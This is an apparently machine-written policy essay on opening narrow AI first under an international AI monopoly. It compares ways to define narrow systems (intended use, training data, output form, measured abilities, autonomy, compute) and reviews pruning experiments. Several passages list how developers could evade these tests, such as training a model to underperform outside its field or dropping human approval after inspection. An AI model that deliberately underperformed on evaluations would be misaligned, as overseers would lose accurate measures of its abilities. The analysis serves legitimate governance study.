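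The evidence for the autumn results is less direct. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October papers to the "internal frontier model" behind the Navier–Stokes proof, but does not specify whether it is general-purpose. The company plans to release the model to scientists and talks of testing its internal models on "mathematics and other sciences", so the model is unlikely to be a specialised prover. OpenAI may still have given it a great deal of extra mathematical training, which would make it a general system with a speciality.

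The low cost of most of these results also suggests that they were not the product of brute force. Finding the ten August solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at OpenAI's prices for another of its models. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average one used about three hours of the company's premium chatbot service. Navier–Stokes cost far more. The agents took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. That comes to about $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison uses for a rough estimate.

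GPT-6 Astra also translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which took another 17 hours. AlphaProof had specialised in this work. The narrow component that remains in these projects is the proof checker, which is ordinary software, not AI. Perhaps someone could now build a specialised prover that matches the general models, but nobody has demonstrated one.

So Aguirre's March 2025 claim has held up poorly in mathematics. If governments had allowed only narrow development from that month, these proofs would probably not exist yet. It is less clear how much people outside mathematics would have lost. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, reports that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes proof may be years away, if they ever come. Huiberts thinks one of the optimisation results has limited practical relevance. The result shows that the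 simplex method, a standard technique, must sometimes be slow if it moves strictly from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. The software that companies use does not follow that textbook version, and the smallest example in the proof has 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions.

A proof is also unusually easy to share. If the consortium had the only model that could prove such things, it could post the results for everyone, as OpenAI did in October, and a mathematician in Nairobi could use them as well as anyone. But she would be worse off if she wanted to work on a problem that did not interest the consortium. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge spent almost a year on their own approach to Navier–Stokes, using Claude and OpenAI's coding agent heavily. They could do this because several companies were selling access to strong general models.

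The larger worry is that mathematics may be only the first field where general systems far outperform narrow ones. After the Riemann proof, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the same methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, engineers and chip designers would also do far better with general systems, and people would lose more every year by going without them. The consortium would also have more reason to keep those systems reserved, since AI research is the ability that MacAskill most wants to restrict. Drug development would probably change more slowly, because the decisive test of a drug is a trial on people.

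### Would narrow AI keep countries and companies on board?

The argument for opening narrow AI early is partly political. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill argues that countries outside the international project would have less incentive to build a rival AI industry if they could already use many advanced systems. They would feel less left behind, and because they would grow richer and their leaders would be better advised, they would have more to lose by upsetting the arrangement.

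He adds that a country benefits when its rivals have certain abilities. For example, if AI could find trades or treaties that benefit both sides, the United States would be better off if its adversary had that AI as well. Companies might accept the plan more readily than a blanket ban, because they could keep doing cutting-edge research and profiting from it. With subsidies and a chance to buy shares in the joint project, they might even be better off than they are now. Aguirre expects a ban on the largest systems to push companies towards making smaller ones better and more specialised, and he thinks this would leave more room for start-ups.

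MacAskill, however, describes a more generous offer than narrow-first opening, since his smaller monopoly could leave companies free to build general chatbots. Under narrow-first opening, a company like OpenAI or Anthropic would lose its main product line once its existing models became outdated. The firms that might start a race to AGI would lose the most. A firm that makes software for reading scans would be content, but it was probably never going to start such a race.

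Letting outsiders develop narrow AI themselves gives them more reason to stay in the agreement, but it also reduces what they would lose by leaving. Once a country trains its own models, the consortium can no longer punish cheating by cutting off its supply of models, and the country has chips and engineers that it could redirect to a general model. The members could keep some leverage by controlling the supply of new chips, but outsiders would then be right to see their freedom to develop as conditional.

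Governments that want general capability itself would be the hardest to satisfy. A general agent can do many kinds of office work, whereas someone has to build, test and maintain a separate narrow system for each kind. Aguirre expects that without AGI, many fewer workers would lose their whole job to an AI agent, although he still predicts huge displacement over a period of years. A government worried about unemployment would welcome fewer job losses, but one with an ageing workforce and a large debt might think it had agreed to give up economic growth.

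Aguirre replies that a country that built superintelligence would lose power to it rather than gain military power. He argues that a race between the United States and China would therefore only decide which of them loses power first. He wants the American government to spend its money on secure software, chips with built-in controls, and AI that engineers can prove is safe.

That is a good argument against a race in which everyone loses control. It is weaker once a consortium exists, because the consortium's purpose is to develop advanced AI and keep it under control. A country outside would see a group of foreign governments with a general system that was, by their own account, under their control. It would not be convinced that general AI is useless to its owners, and benefits from narrow AI, such as excellent weather forecasts, would not make up for being left out. It might accept a say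 in how the consortium used its general system. Narrow AI could make such an agreement easier to reach, but could hardly replace it.

The Navier–Stokes affair suggests how little it takes to start a race. OpenAI says it began its effort on September 1 after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. It later realised that one rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. OpenAI had its own proof four days after it started. It offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. The prize was $1 million, less than the computation would have cost at public prices. Governments may be more patient than companies, but OpenAI reacted to news that a rival might be ahead even though it already had excellent models and plenty of revenue.

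### The cost of waiting

Aguirre accepts that people would wait longer for cures, and calls this "a real cost". Better AI would shorten only part of the wait. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug for it. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on the placebo. The company had picked its candidate drug about four years earlier and still needed larger trials before it could sell it. A general model might have found a better molecule, or several, but testing in patients would have taken just as long.

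Some benefits would still be delayed. Aguirre argues that rushing is riskier than waiting. If only AGI can bring some great benefit, humanity can build AGI later, once it is safe, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". If humanity rushes and loses control, it may not get a second attempt.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Let D be the number of deaths that a year's delay would cause, and N the number of people a catastrophe would kill. Counting every life equally, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than

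p = D / N

According to the United Nations, about 62 million people died in 2024, or about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose, unrealistically, that general AI would have prevented all of those deaths. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. More realistically, suppose the delay held up treatments that would prevent 1% of cancer deaths, or about 97,000 deaths a year. The delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than roughly 1 in 85,000.

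Anyone who thinks that uncontrolled AI has even a few per cent chance of killing everyone will find these thresholds low. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. It also leaves out the possibility that AI would greatly extend healthy life, which would make each year of delay more harmful to people who are old or ill now. But the result depends most on the assumption that waiting reduces the risk at all. A year's delay might lower the risk by several percentage points if researchers learn to control general systems in that time, but it might raise the risk if they learn little while better chips and methods bring a secret project within reach of more people.

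Aguirre's "almost everyone" also holds only if the wait is short, and Scher and colleagues think a halt might last for decades. Even in a ten-year delay, about 620 million people would die at the 2024 rate, equal to roughly one in thirteen of the people alive today. General AI would not have saved most of them, but for those it could have saved, the delay would be as irreversible as any disaster.

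A consortium changes the comparison because it would be building general AI throughout. Its own laboratory could still cause a catastrophe, so keeping others out would remove only the additional risk they would bring. Keeping them out would also set medicine back less, because the consortium could use its general models for cancer research from the start and share the results. The choice then depends on how much faster many developers would find cures than one would, and how much more likely they would be to cause a disaster. Hausenloy and colleagues' own doubts about the efficiency of a single facility suggest that the difference in speed is not small.

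The members might also prolong the wait after it had served its purpose. They would have the world's most valuable technology to themselves, and they would judge whether it was safe to let others in. They could always point to some risk as a reason to keep waiting. An outside government that foresaw this would put little value on a promise of general AI later, and might start building its own.

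## How can a rule say which systems are narrow?

A company needs to know before it starts a training run whether its model would count as narrow. Officials could classify the model by its intended use, its training data, the form of its input and output, its measured abilities, its capacity to act without supervision, or the amount of computation used to train it. All six tests misclassify some systems, and a determined developer could nominally pass most of them while building a general system.

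### Intended use and training data

The simplest rule would go by intended use. For example, if the members opened the reading of medical scans, a developer could declare that its model is for reading scans and begin training. This works for most of today's scientific models, whose makers had one job in mind, but it depends heavily on wording. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a system looks very general if its use case is described as "social media" and much less general if it is described as predicting the next token. Aguirre warns against the second kind of description, which some people use to call language models narrow. Predicting text well takes so many abilities that a model trained only to do that is surprisingly general.

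A developer could pass this test by declaring on a form that a general chatbot is an assistant for insurance claims. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* suggests counting the tasks that outsiders can ask a system to do, which an inspector could at least check by trying the system. But a general chatbot would also pass that inspection if the developer added a filter that refused every request unrelated to insurance, and the developer could remove the filter the next day.

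Training data is harder to disguise. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot draft a contract, and officials can inspect a sample of the data. A test based on training data gives clear results for proteins, crystals and weather, but it works less well in fields that keep their records in ordinary language. A hospital's files contain letters, referrals and notes about patients' families, and a model trained on enough of them would learn to read and write. The test would also hold back some narrow systems, such as speech transcription programs, which have to learn from people talking about all kinds of subjects.

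A developer could take an existing general model, train it further on a few million medical scans and declare only the scans as its training data. It could also have a general model write the "medical" data. To count the computation behind a model, Aguirre would trace every calculation that could have changed its output, including those used to produce its training data, and stop only where a person had significantly changed the input. Inspectors could trace data the same way to detect both evasions, but they would need honest records from every company along the chain.

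### The form of input and output

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act, define general-purpose models partly by the type of output they produce. The Commission expects models that generate language, as text or speech, to be more general than others because they can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It counts computer code as text. It also treats models that turn text into images or video as potentially general-purpose, since people can ask them for almost any picture.

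Anyone can check within a minute whether a model writes sentences, which is a large advantage over the other tests. The difficulty is with models that do many things but don't produce human language. ESM3 is a family of protein models that can propose new proteins, predict their structures, work backwards from a structure to a sequence and annotate what a protein does. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that ESM3 appears to escape the EU's rules for general-purpose models because it does not produce human language. The paper suggests that the Commission could treat breadth within one field as generality.

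Their reason is that ESM3 might help someone make a biological weapon, and under the Act only a general-purpose model can count as a systemic risk. A consortium could instead class ESM3 as narrow and still keep it reserved as dangerous. Another of Qureshi and colleagues' remedies would work similarly in the EU by letting the Commission regulate a dangerous model whether or not it was general.

A developer could pass the output test by keeping a general model and restricting what it can output. Suppose a model reads and reasons in English but can send only commands for a laboratory robot. It would count as a robot controller under the test because it outputs no language. But it would still have its general ability, and an engineer could reconnect a text output later.

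### Measured abilities

A rule that tests what a model can do comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "narrow". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate generality instead of intelligence, because they can measure how broadly and how reliably a model performs. But breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale, whose highest level covers every cognitive task that people can do. A law that opens some systems to outside developers and reserves others for the monopoly has to set a cutoff somewhere on such a scale.

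*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for distinguishing general-purpose models from others under the AI Act. It covers four areas of ability: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each test question is graded by how much of each ability it demands. To test a model's reasoning at level 3, an evaluator takes the questions that demand level 3 reasoning and discards any that demand more than level 3 of another ability. The model's reasoning score is the level at which it gets half the questions right. The evaluator then either averages the scores for the four areas and compares the result with a threshold, or requires a pass in, say, three of the four.

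The choice of threshold matters far more than the choice of average. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.30, GPT-4o 3.90 and o1 5.33. Burden and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 4.0 fits most people's sense of which models are truly general, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But by the averages in their table, GPT-4o would fall just below the threshold. A 14-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation would pass, with 4.13.

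A developer that wanted its model to count as narrow could train it to fail at everything outside its declared field. People who study AI tests usually worry about the opposite problem, scores that are too high. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), for example, cites research showing that many leading models have memorised test questions. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test conditions to prevent deliberate underperformance, but a skilled developer might still get around them.

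Testing has two further drawbacks for a ban on development. Evaluators cannot test a model until someone has trained at least part of it. The tests also go out of date, and a related proposal in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* calls for an update every six months.

### Ability to act

A narrow system may also act autonomously, so a test of autonomy cannot identify narrow systems. It could still help members decide which narrow systems need closer scrutiny.

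The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and asks the agent for help. At the middle level, the agent makes the plan and consults the user about it. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, so the same model with the same tools could operate at any level. An independent body could issue certificates stating how an agent behaves.

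That flexibility makes the levels useful to engineers but easy to abuse under a treaty. A developer could require a person to approve every step during the inspection and drop the requirement afterwards. The essay's definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so an agent whose steps another AI approved would count as supervised unless the treaty specified a human being. Aguirre's wording is safer against a developer who changes the system after inspection, because he counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so.

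### Training computation

The table uses published figures to show how limits on computation would sort narrow systems from general ones. It lists six models in order of computation and applies the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP found in both MAGIC and Scher and colleagues' draft.

| Model | Field | Training computation (FLOP) | Under a 10<sup>24</sup> limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein structures | About 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Below |
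| ProtBERT | Protein sequences | 6.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Below |
| Qwen3-4B | General language | 8.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Below |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Above |
| Qwen3-8B | General language | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Above |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | About 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Above |

The limit would block the two largest biology models but allow Qwen3-4B, a small general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would allow all six. Evo 2's training compute could grow about 450-fold before reaching that limit, but so could that of a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute.

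The AlphaFold figure is rough and comes from Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives the figure for ProtBERT, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) calculates those for the two Qwen models. For Evo 2, *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* reports up to 40 billion parameters and over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Counting each nucleotide as a token, the usual formula gives:

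C = 6 × (4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Evo 2's design differs from that of a standard language model, so this is an approximation, but *C3P* (2026) uses the same formula to compare DNA models.

Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion. They give 771 billion tokens of training data. With that much data, the formula gives only 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for the smallest version. It gives 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the largest, and the published figure fits if that model went through the data a little more than twice. The smallest version, which anybody can download, probably took around a hundredth of the limit, so a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> would not have covered it.

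Even the largest ESM3 exceeds the limit by only 7%. The Commission lets developers estimate their computation to within 30%, so an honest developer might have reported the run as legal.

A less honest developer would look for computation that the rules leave out. When a smaller model is distilled from a larger one, the Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model, whereas Aguirre does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on its maker's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original computation. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It is stricter, and counts fine-tuning and any other process that optimises a model's parameters as training. It also has a rule to stop developers from reducing their computation total by using less precise arithmetic.

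Computation is also a poor guide to what members fear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the most capable part of general-purpose AI, so a model such as Qwen3-4B can be general without being especially powerful. A consortium might be willing to leave such models unrestricted, but its rule would then restrict systems according to their power, and it should not claim to be opening narrow AI.

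### Aguirre's tiers and safe harbours

Aguirre combines several of these tests. He asks whether a system is strong in each of three properties:

- **Autonomy:** it can perform many-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, and GPT-4 does not.
- **Generality:** it has a wide scope, does things its developers did not deliberately train it for, and can learn new tasks. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators do not.
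- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general model, across a broad range. AlphaFold and o3 qualify, and GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties a system has determines its risk tier. In the table below, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
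| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that limits the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
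| RT-4 | Above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training or 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second in use | Banned | Banned |

A consortium could not open narrow AI first by starting with the lowest tiers. AlphaFold and GPT-4 are both in RT-1 because each is strong in one property, but only AlphaFold is narrow. A chatbot that only answers questions also enters RT-2 once it reaches expert level, as today's best models do in many subjects, even though its range may be no wider than before. Members could still borrow the scheme's definition of strong generality.

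Aguirre uses similar categories to assign liability for harm. Developers and operators of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove fault. Any one of them could be required to pay the full amount. Under a "safe harbour", a developer would face only ordinary liability if its system were weak, narrow or passive. A weak system performs below human expert level at its intended tasks. A narrow one has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks that its developer specifically designed and trained it for. A passive one can do very little without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification".

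Safe harbours also cover systems that are demonstrably safe and those well below the computation caps. A developer whose system is well below the caps need only supply credible estimates of its computation. Showing that a system is demonstrably safe would require a written safety case approved by an agency or accredited auditor, so a label alone would not be enough.

The phrase about modest modification appears only in the definition of passive systems. The word "fixed" may imply the same condition for narrow systems, but a treaty should include that condition explicitly. Otherwise a developer could truthfully call its model narrow at the audit, knowing that a week of fine-tuning would change that.

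### The European Union's definition

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many different products. Developers have to guess what "wide" means. The Commission considers it impossible to list the tasks precisely, so its guidelines treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

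The Commission's first draft suggested 10<sup>22</sup>, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because academic and other non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research.

The shortcut can be wrong in both directions, and the Commission allows exceptions for both. All but one of its examples of models outside the definition involve 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, ten times the threshold. The other is a small language model. Chess and weather models are outside because they generate no language. A model that transcribes speech meets both conditions, but the Commission would still exclude it if it could do nothing else well. The same applies to models that sharpen or repair images or write music from prompts.

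These examples are sensible, but they show that the shortcut works only for easy cases. Someone still has to judge whether the transcription program's range of tasks is narrow, which is the question the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

Misclassifying a model also has milder consequences in the EU than it would under a monopoly. The maker of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document it, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those who do not comply, but the EU does not ban general-purpose models as such. Under a monopoly, whether a model counted as general-purpose would determine whether a company could train it at all. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

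Members would also have to extend the definition to models that developers use for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The definition leaves these models out, but a rule about reserved development has to cover them.

### Six systems under both schemes

The table applies the two schemes to six kinds of system. Aguirre classifies AlphaFold himself and describes self-driving cars as autonomous but not general. The other entries in his column are inferences from his definitions. The Commission names weather models as an example, and the other entries in the EU column apply its criterion.

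| System | Aguirre | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | RT-1; narrow | Not general-purpose |
| Weather model | RT-1; narrow | Not general-purpose |
| Self-driving system | RT-1, or RT-2 if it drives at expert level; narrow | Not general-purpose, unless it can also generate language |
| Theorem prover | RT-1 or RT-2; narrow | Presumed general-purpose above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, with an exception likely |
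| Medical chatbot | RT-2 if it is general and at expert level; passive | General-purpose if the model underneath is |
| Coding agent | RT-2 if narrow, RT-3 if general | Presumed general-purpose above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

All the schemes classify AlphaFold, weather models and the self-driving system as narrow. Aguirre's scheme might still require the self-driving system's developer to register the training run and pass an audit, because the car acts by itself. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't apply to the self-driving system.

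A specialised theorem prover such as AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which is code. The Commission counts code as text, so a large prover would be presumed general and its developer would have to argue for an exception. Under Aguirre's definitions, it is narrow from the start, but it is unclear whether searching for three days without help is the kind of many-step action he means by strong autonomy.

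The medical chatbot is the most likely to get a misleading label. Its maker would describe it as a medical product, and by intended use it is. But if it runs on a general language model, it can probably also write a sonnet or a tax return, even if its maker has instructed it to refuse. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model can be general-purpose even if its developer tuned it to be particularly good at one task. Aguirre would probably also call the chatbot general, but would exempt its maker from strict liability if the chatbot were passive.

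The schemes differ most sharply over game-playing systems and image generators. Aguirre gives MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as an example of strong generality, while the Commission excludes models trained specifically to play chess or video games from its general-purpose category. Aguirre says image generators lack strong generality, but the Commission presumes that large ones are general-purpose.

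A combination of tests would be harder to cheat than any one of them, because a developer would have to get around several at once. The members could call a system narrow only if it took no open-ended instructions, produced output in a format named in its permit, did poorly on tests outside its field, and still did so after modest fine-tuning. The amount of computation would determine how thoroughly officials examined the system. However, more systems that are in fact narrow would fail. The transcription program, for example, would need an exemption because its output can be any sentence.

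### The coding agent

A coding agent is one of the most general systems in use, measured by the number of tasks outsiders can request, because it can write a program for almost any task a computer can do. For example, it can write a script to sort a clinic's blood tests or forecast a shop's sales. Yet its maker could call programming a single job, and Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as an example of Tool AI.

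A capable coding agent is strong in autonomy and intelligence, so its treatment under Aguirre's scheme depends on whether it is also general. The developer of a general agent needs approval before training, while the developer of a narrow one only has to register the run and could also claim the safe harbour. In the EU, a developer could argue that its model only writes code and so qualifies for the same exception as the transcription program. That argument looks weak, because code can be used for so many different tasks.

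A bigger problem than the range of tasks is that programming includes AI development, such as writing training software, running experiments and looking for more efficient methods. *Bench-2-CoP* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes automated AI research in its list of model capabilities, and MacAskill's smaller monopoly would restrict this ability first. If members exempted coding agents as narrow, a company could lawfully build an excellent one and use it to design the general-purpose system that the treaty forbids. The company could also pass on better training methods to someone more willing to break the law.

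Members could deal with this by keeping any system reserved if it significantly speeds up AI research, however narrow it is. They would then have to measure that ability, but fixing a faulty training script takes much the same skill as fixing any other script. A strict limit might therefore rule out most of the agents that software companies would pay for. Limiting an agent to a small part of programming would be easier to enforce. A model that only translated COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, into a modern one could be opened early. An agent that could take on any programming job would probably have to wait until members were ready to open general-purpose systems too.

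## Can a strong narrow model be built without a general one?

A company with permission to build a COBOL translator would probably start with a general language model that can already read English and several programming languages, and train it further on COBOL. If that is the only way to get a good translator, the permission is of little use to a company that cannot train or obtain a general model. How much development a narrow-first opening would allow in practice therefore depends on which narrow models developers can build without a general one.

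### Four routes to a narrow model

To train a model from scratch, the developer sets its parameters to random values and then trains it only on data from the chosen field, so everything the model learns comes from that data.

Fine-tuning takes a finished general model and continues its training on data from the target field. A short training run is often enough, because the model already handles language or images. Most specialised models are made this way, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI*. The fine-tuned model usually keeps much of the original's general ability.

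In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher" model. When the teacher is a language model, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which are more informative than the single token that actually came next. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that the developer needs a trained teacher or has to train both models.

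Pruning means deleting parts of a large model and usually retraining what is left. To decide which parts to delete, Michaud and colleagues compare the model's average error on the chosen field, L, with and without each part:

score = |L(whole model) − L(model without the part)|

They delete the parts with the lowest scores first. In large models, where testing every part would take too long, they estimate the scores.

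Only training from scratch avoids the need for a general model.

### The parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a hard skill from examples of that skill alone. They used an artificial task based on parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each example consists of control bits followed by task bits, and the control bits determine which task bits count towards the answer.

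A small version could have two control bits, A and B, and the task bits 101100. A selects the first three task bits and B selects the last three.

| Control bits switched on | Task bits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 2 | Even |
| B | 100 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B | 101100 | 3 | Odd |

During training, the network gets the bits and the right answer, and must learn which task bits matter. A network that can already do A and B has a shortcut to the composite task, because the combined answer is odd whenever exactly one of the answers to A and B is odd.

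The real experiment had 64 task bits and four simple tasks, each using four of those bits. The composite task used all 16 bits from the simple tasks. When the training data contained all five tasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 did.

Parity is hard to learn directly because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than chance, so its results don't show that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of a successful network computes the four small parities and the next layer combines them. Consistent with that explanation, networks with one hidden layer instead of two learned much more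 slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. All the extra tasks that helped were components of the target task, so even at face value the result does not show that a narrow model needs general training. By analogy, a model that designs catalysts might first have to learn elementary chemistry and some mathematics, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would need unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

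If a rule classified models by their training data and allowed only data about catalysts, it might exclude the simpler material a model needs to learn the subject. A workable permit would have to cover prerequisites too, and developers would have an incentive to describe almost anything as a prerequisite.

### Handwritten digits and Python code

The same paper also compares the routes on a more ordinary task, recognising handwritten digits, with even digits as the narrow skill. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. Michaud and colleagues looked for small networks that could reach 97% on the even digits with little training data. Pruning the general network worked better than distillation or training from scratch, and only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

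Michaud and colleagues also tested language models, where the narrow skill was predicting the next token in Python programs. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. They compared this approach with training new models on Python from scratch and with distilling models from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Pruning again did substantially better for a given model size and amount of training data.

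They then deleted parts at random. After moderate retraining, the randomly pruned models did about as well as those pruned by score. In one comparison, when the model pruned by score had just recovered the original model's error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one had an error of 1.301. Scoring had apparently not identified a separate set of Python neurons worth keeping. Most of the benefit seems to have come from starting with a general model's parameters, almost regardless of which ones were kept.

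A consortium would want to know what else the pruned models could still do, and Michaud and colleagues did not measure this for the digit or Python models. A model that keeps a random half of a general model's neurons may well keep much of its English. They did check on the parity task, using networks that had learned two separate families of tasks. When they pruned these networks to keep one family, the other disappeared from some but partly survived in others. When they first retrained the network with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could prune harder, and the unwanted family did not survive.

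They also concede that their pruning method was simple and that they did not tune the training settings for each language model. A better method might separate skills that theirs could not.

### What the general model costs

The Python comparison favours pruning partly because it leaves out the compute used to train the general model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) included it in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, deleted about half of it, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. With every pruning method they tried, the pruned model beat a new model of the same size trained only on those last 50 billion tokens.

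The advantage shrank or vanished when the new model could train on all 250 billion tokens. When Xu and colleagues pruned whole layers, the pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight tests and the new one averaged 66.2%. Models pruned by individual parameters usually kept a small lead. With the most accurate method, the pruned model scored 68.1% and the new one 67.2%. Starting from a pruned model also helped less when they deleted more of it, and hardly at all when they deleted about 81%.

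The formula for training computation shows what a general parent is worth. For the version with whole layers removed, the totals are roughly:

- New small model: 6 × (4.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 6.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP
- Training the parent: 6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 9.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP
- Retraining the pruned model: 6 × (4.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

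A developer who already has the larger parent model saves about four-fifths of the computation needed to train the small model directly, but one who must train the parent first uses more than direct training would. The saving grows when a developer makes many small models from the same parent. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral combined pruning and distillation to make successively smaller models from a larger one, which took significantly less computation than training each from scratch.

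These are all small general models, and Xu and colleagues tested theirs on general questions, so the proportions could differ for a specialist model. But the results suggest that a general parent is often a way to save money rather than a necessity, provided the developer has enough data, though many specialised fields do not have 250 billion tokens.

### Where training from scratch works

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures without a general model. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on geometry did as well on olympiad problems as a fine-tuned Gemini model of the same size that had already been trained on mathematical data.

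Michaud and colleagues give driving as another example, since self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. That is less clear now. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with two parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions. The other, which helps with rare and complicated scenes, was "trained using Gemini" and then fine-tuned on driving data. According to Waymo (2026), most driving simulators learn from scratch on road data their makers collected. Waymo built its own on Genie 3, a general model trained on a huge variety of videos, to simulate situations its cars had never met.

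Protein structure and olympiad geometry suit training from scratch because the field's own data contain almost everything the model needs. The data have a consistent format and clear right answers, and they include easy cases as well as hard ones. Everyday driving is similar, but events such as a sofa falling off a lorry are rare in any company's records, so a model trained on examples of falling furniture from elsewhere has an advantage. Hospital notes are probably even less suited to training from scratch. A model needs general knowledge about homes and the human body to understand a note that a patient "can no longer manage the stairs".

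Python is not a closed field, because programs are full of English names and comments and deal with everything from payroll to astronomy. That could be partly why a general parent model helped so much in the Llama experiment, although Michaud and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Confining skills to removable parts

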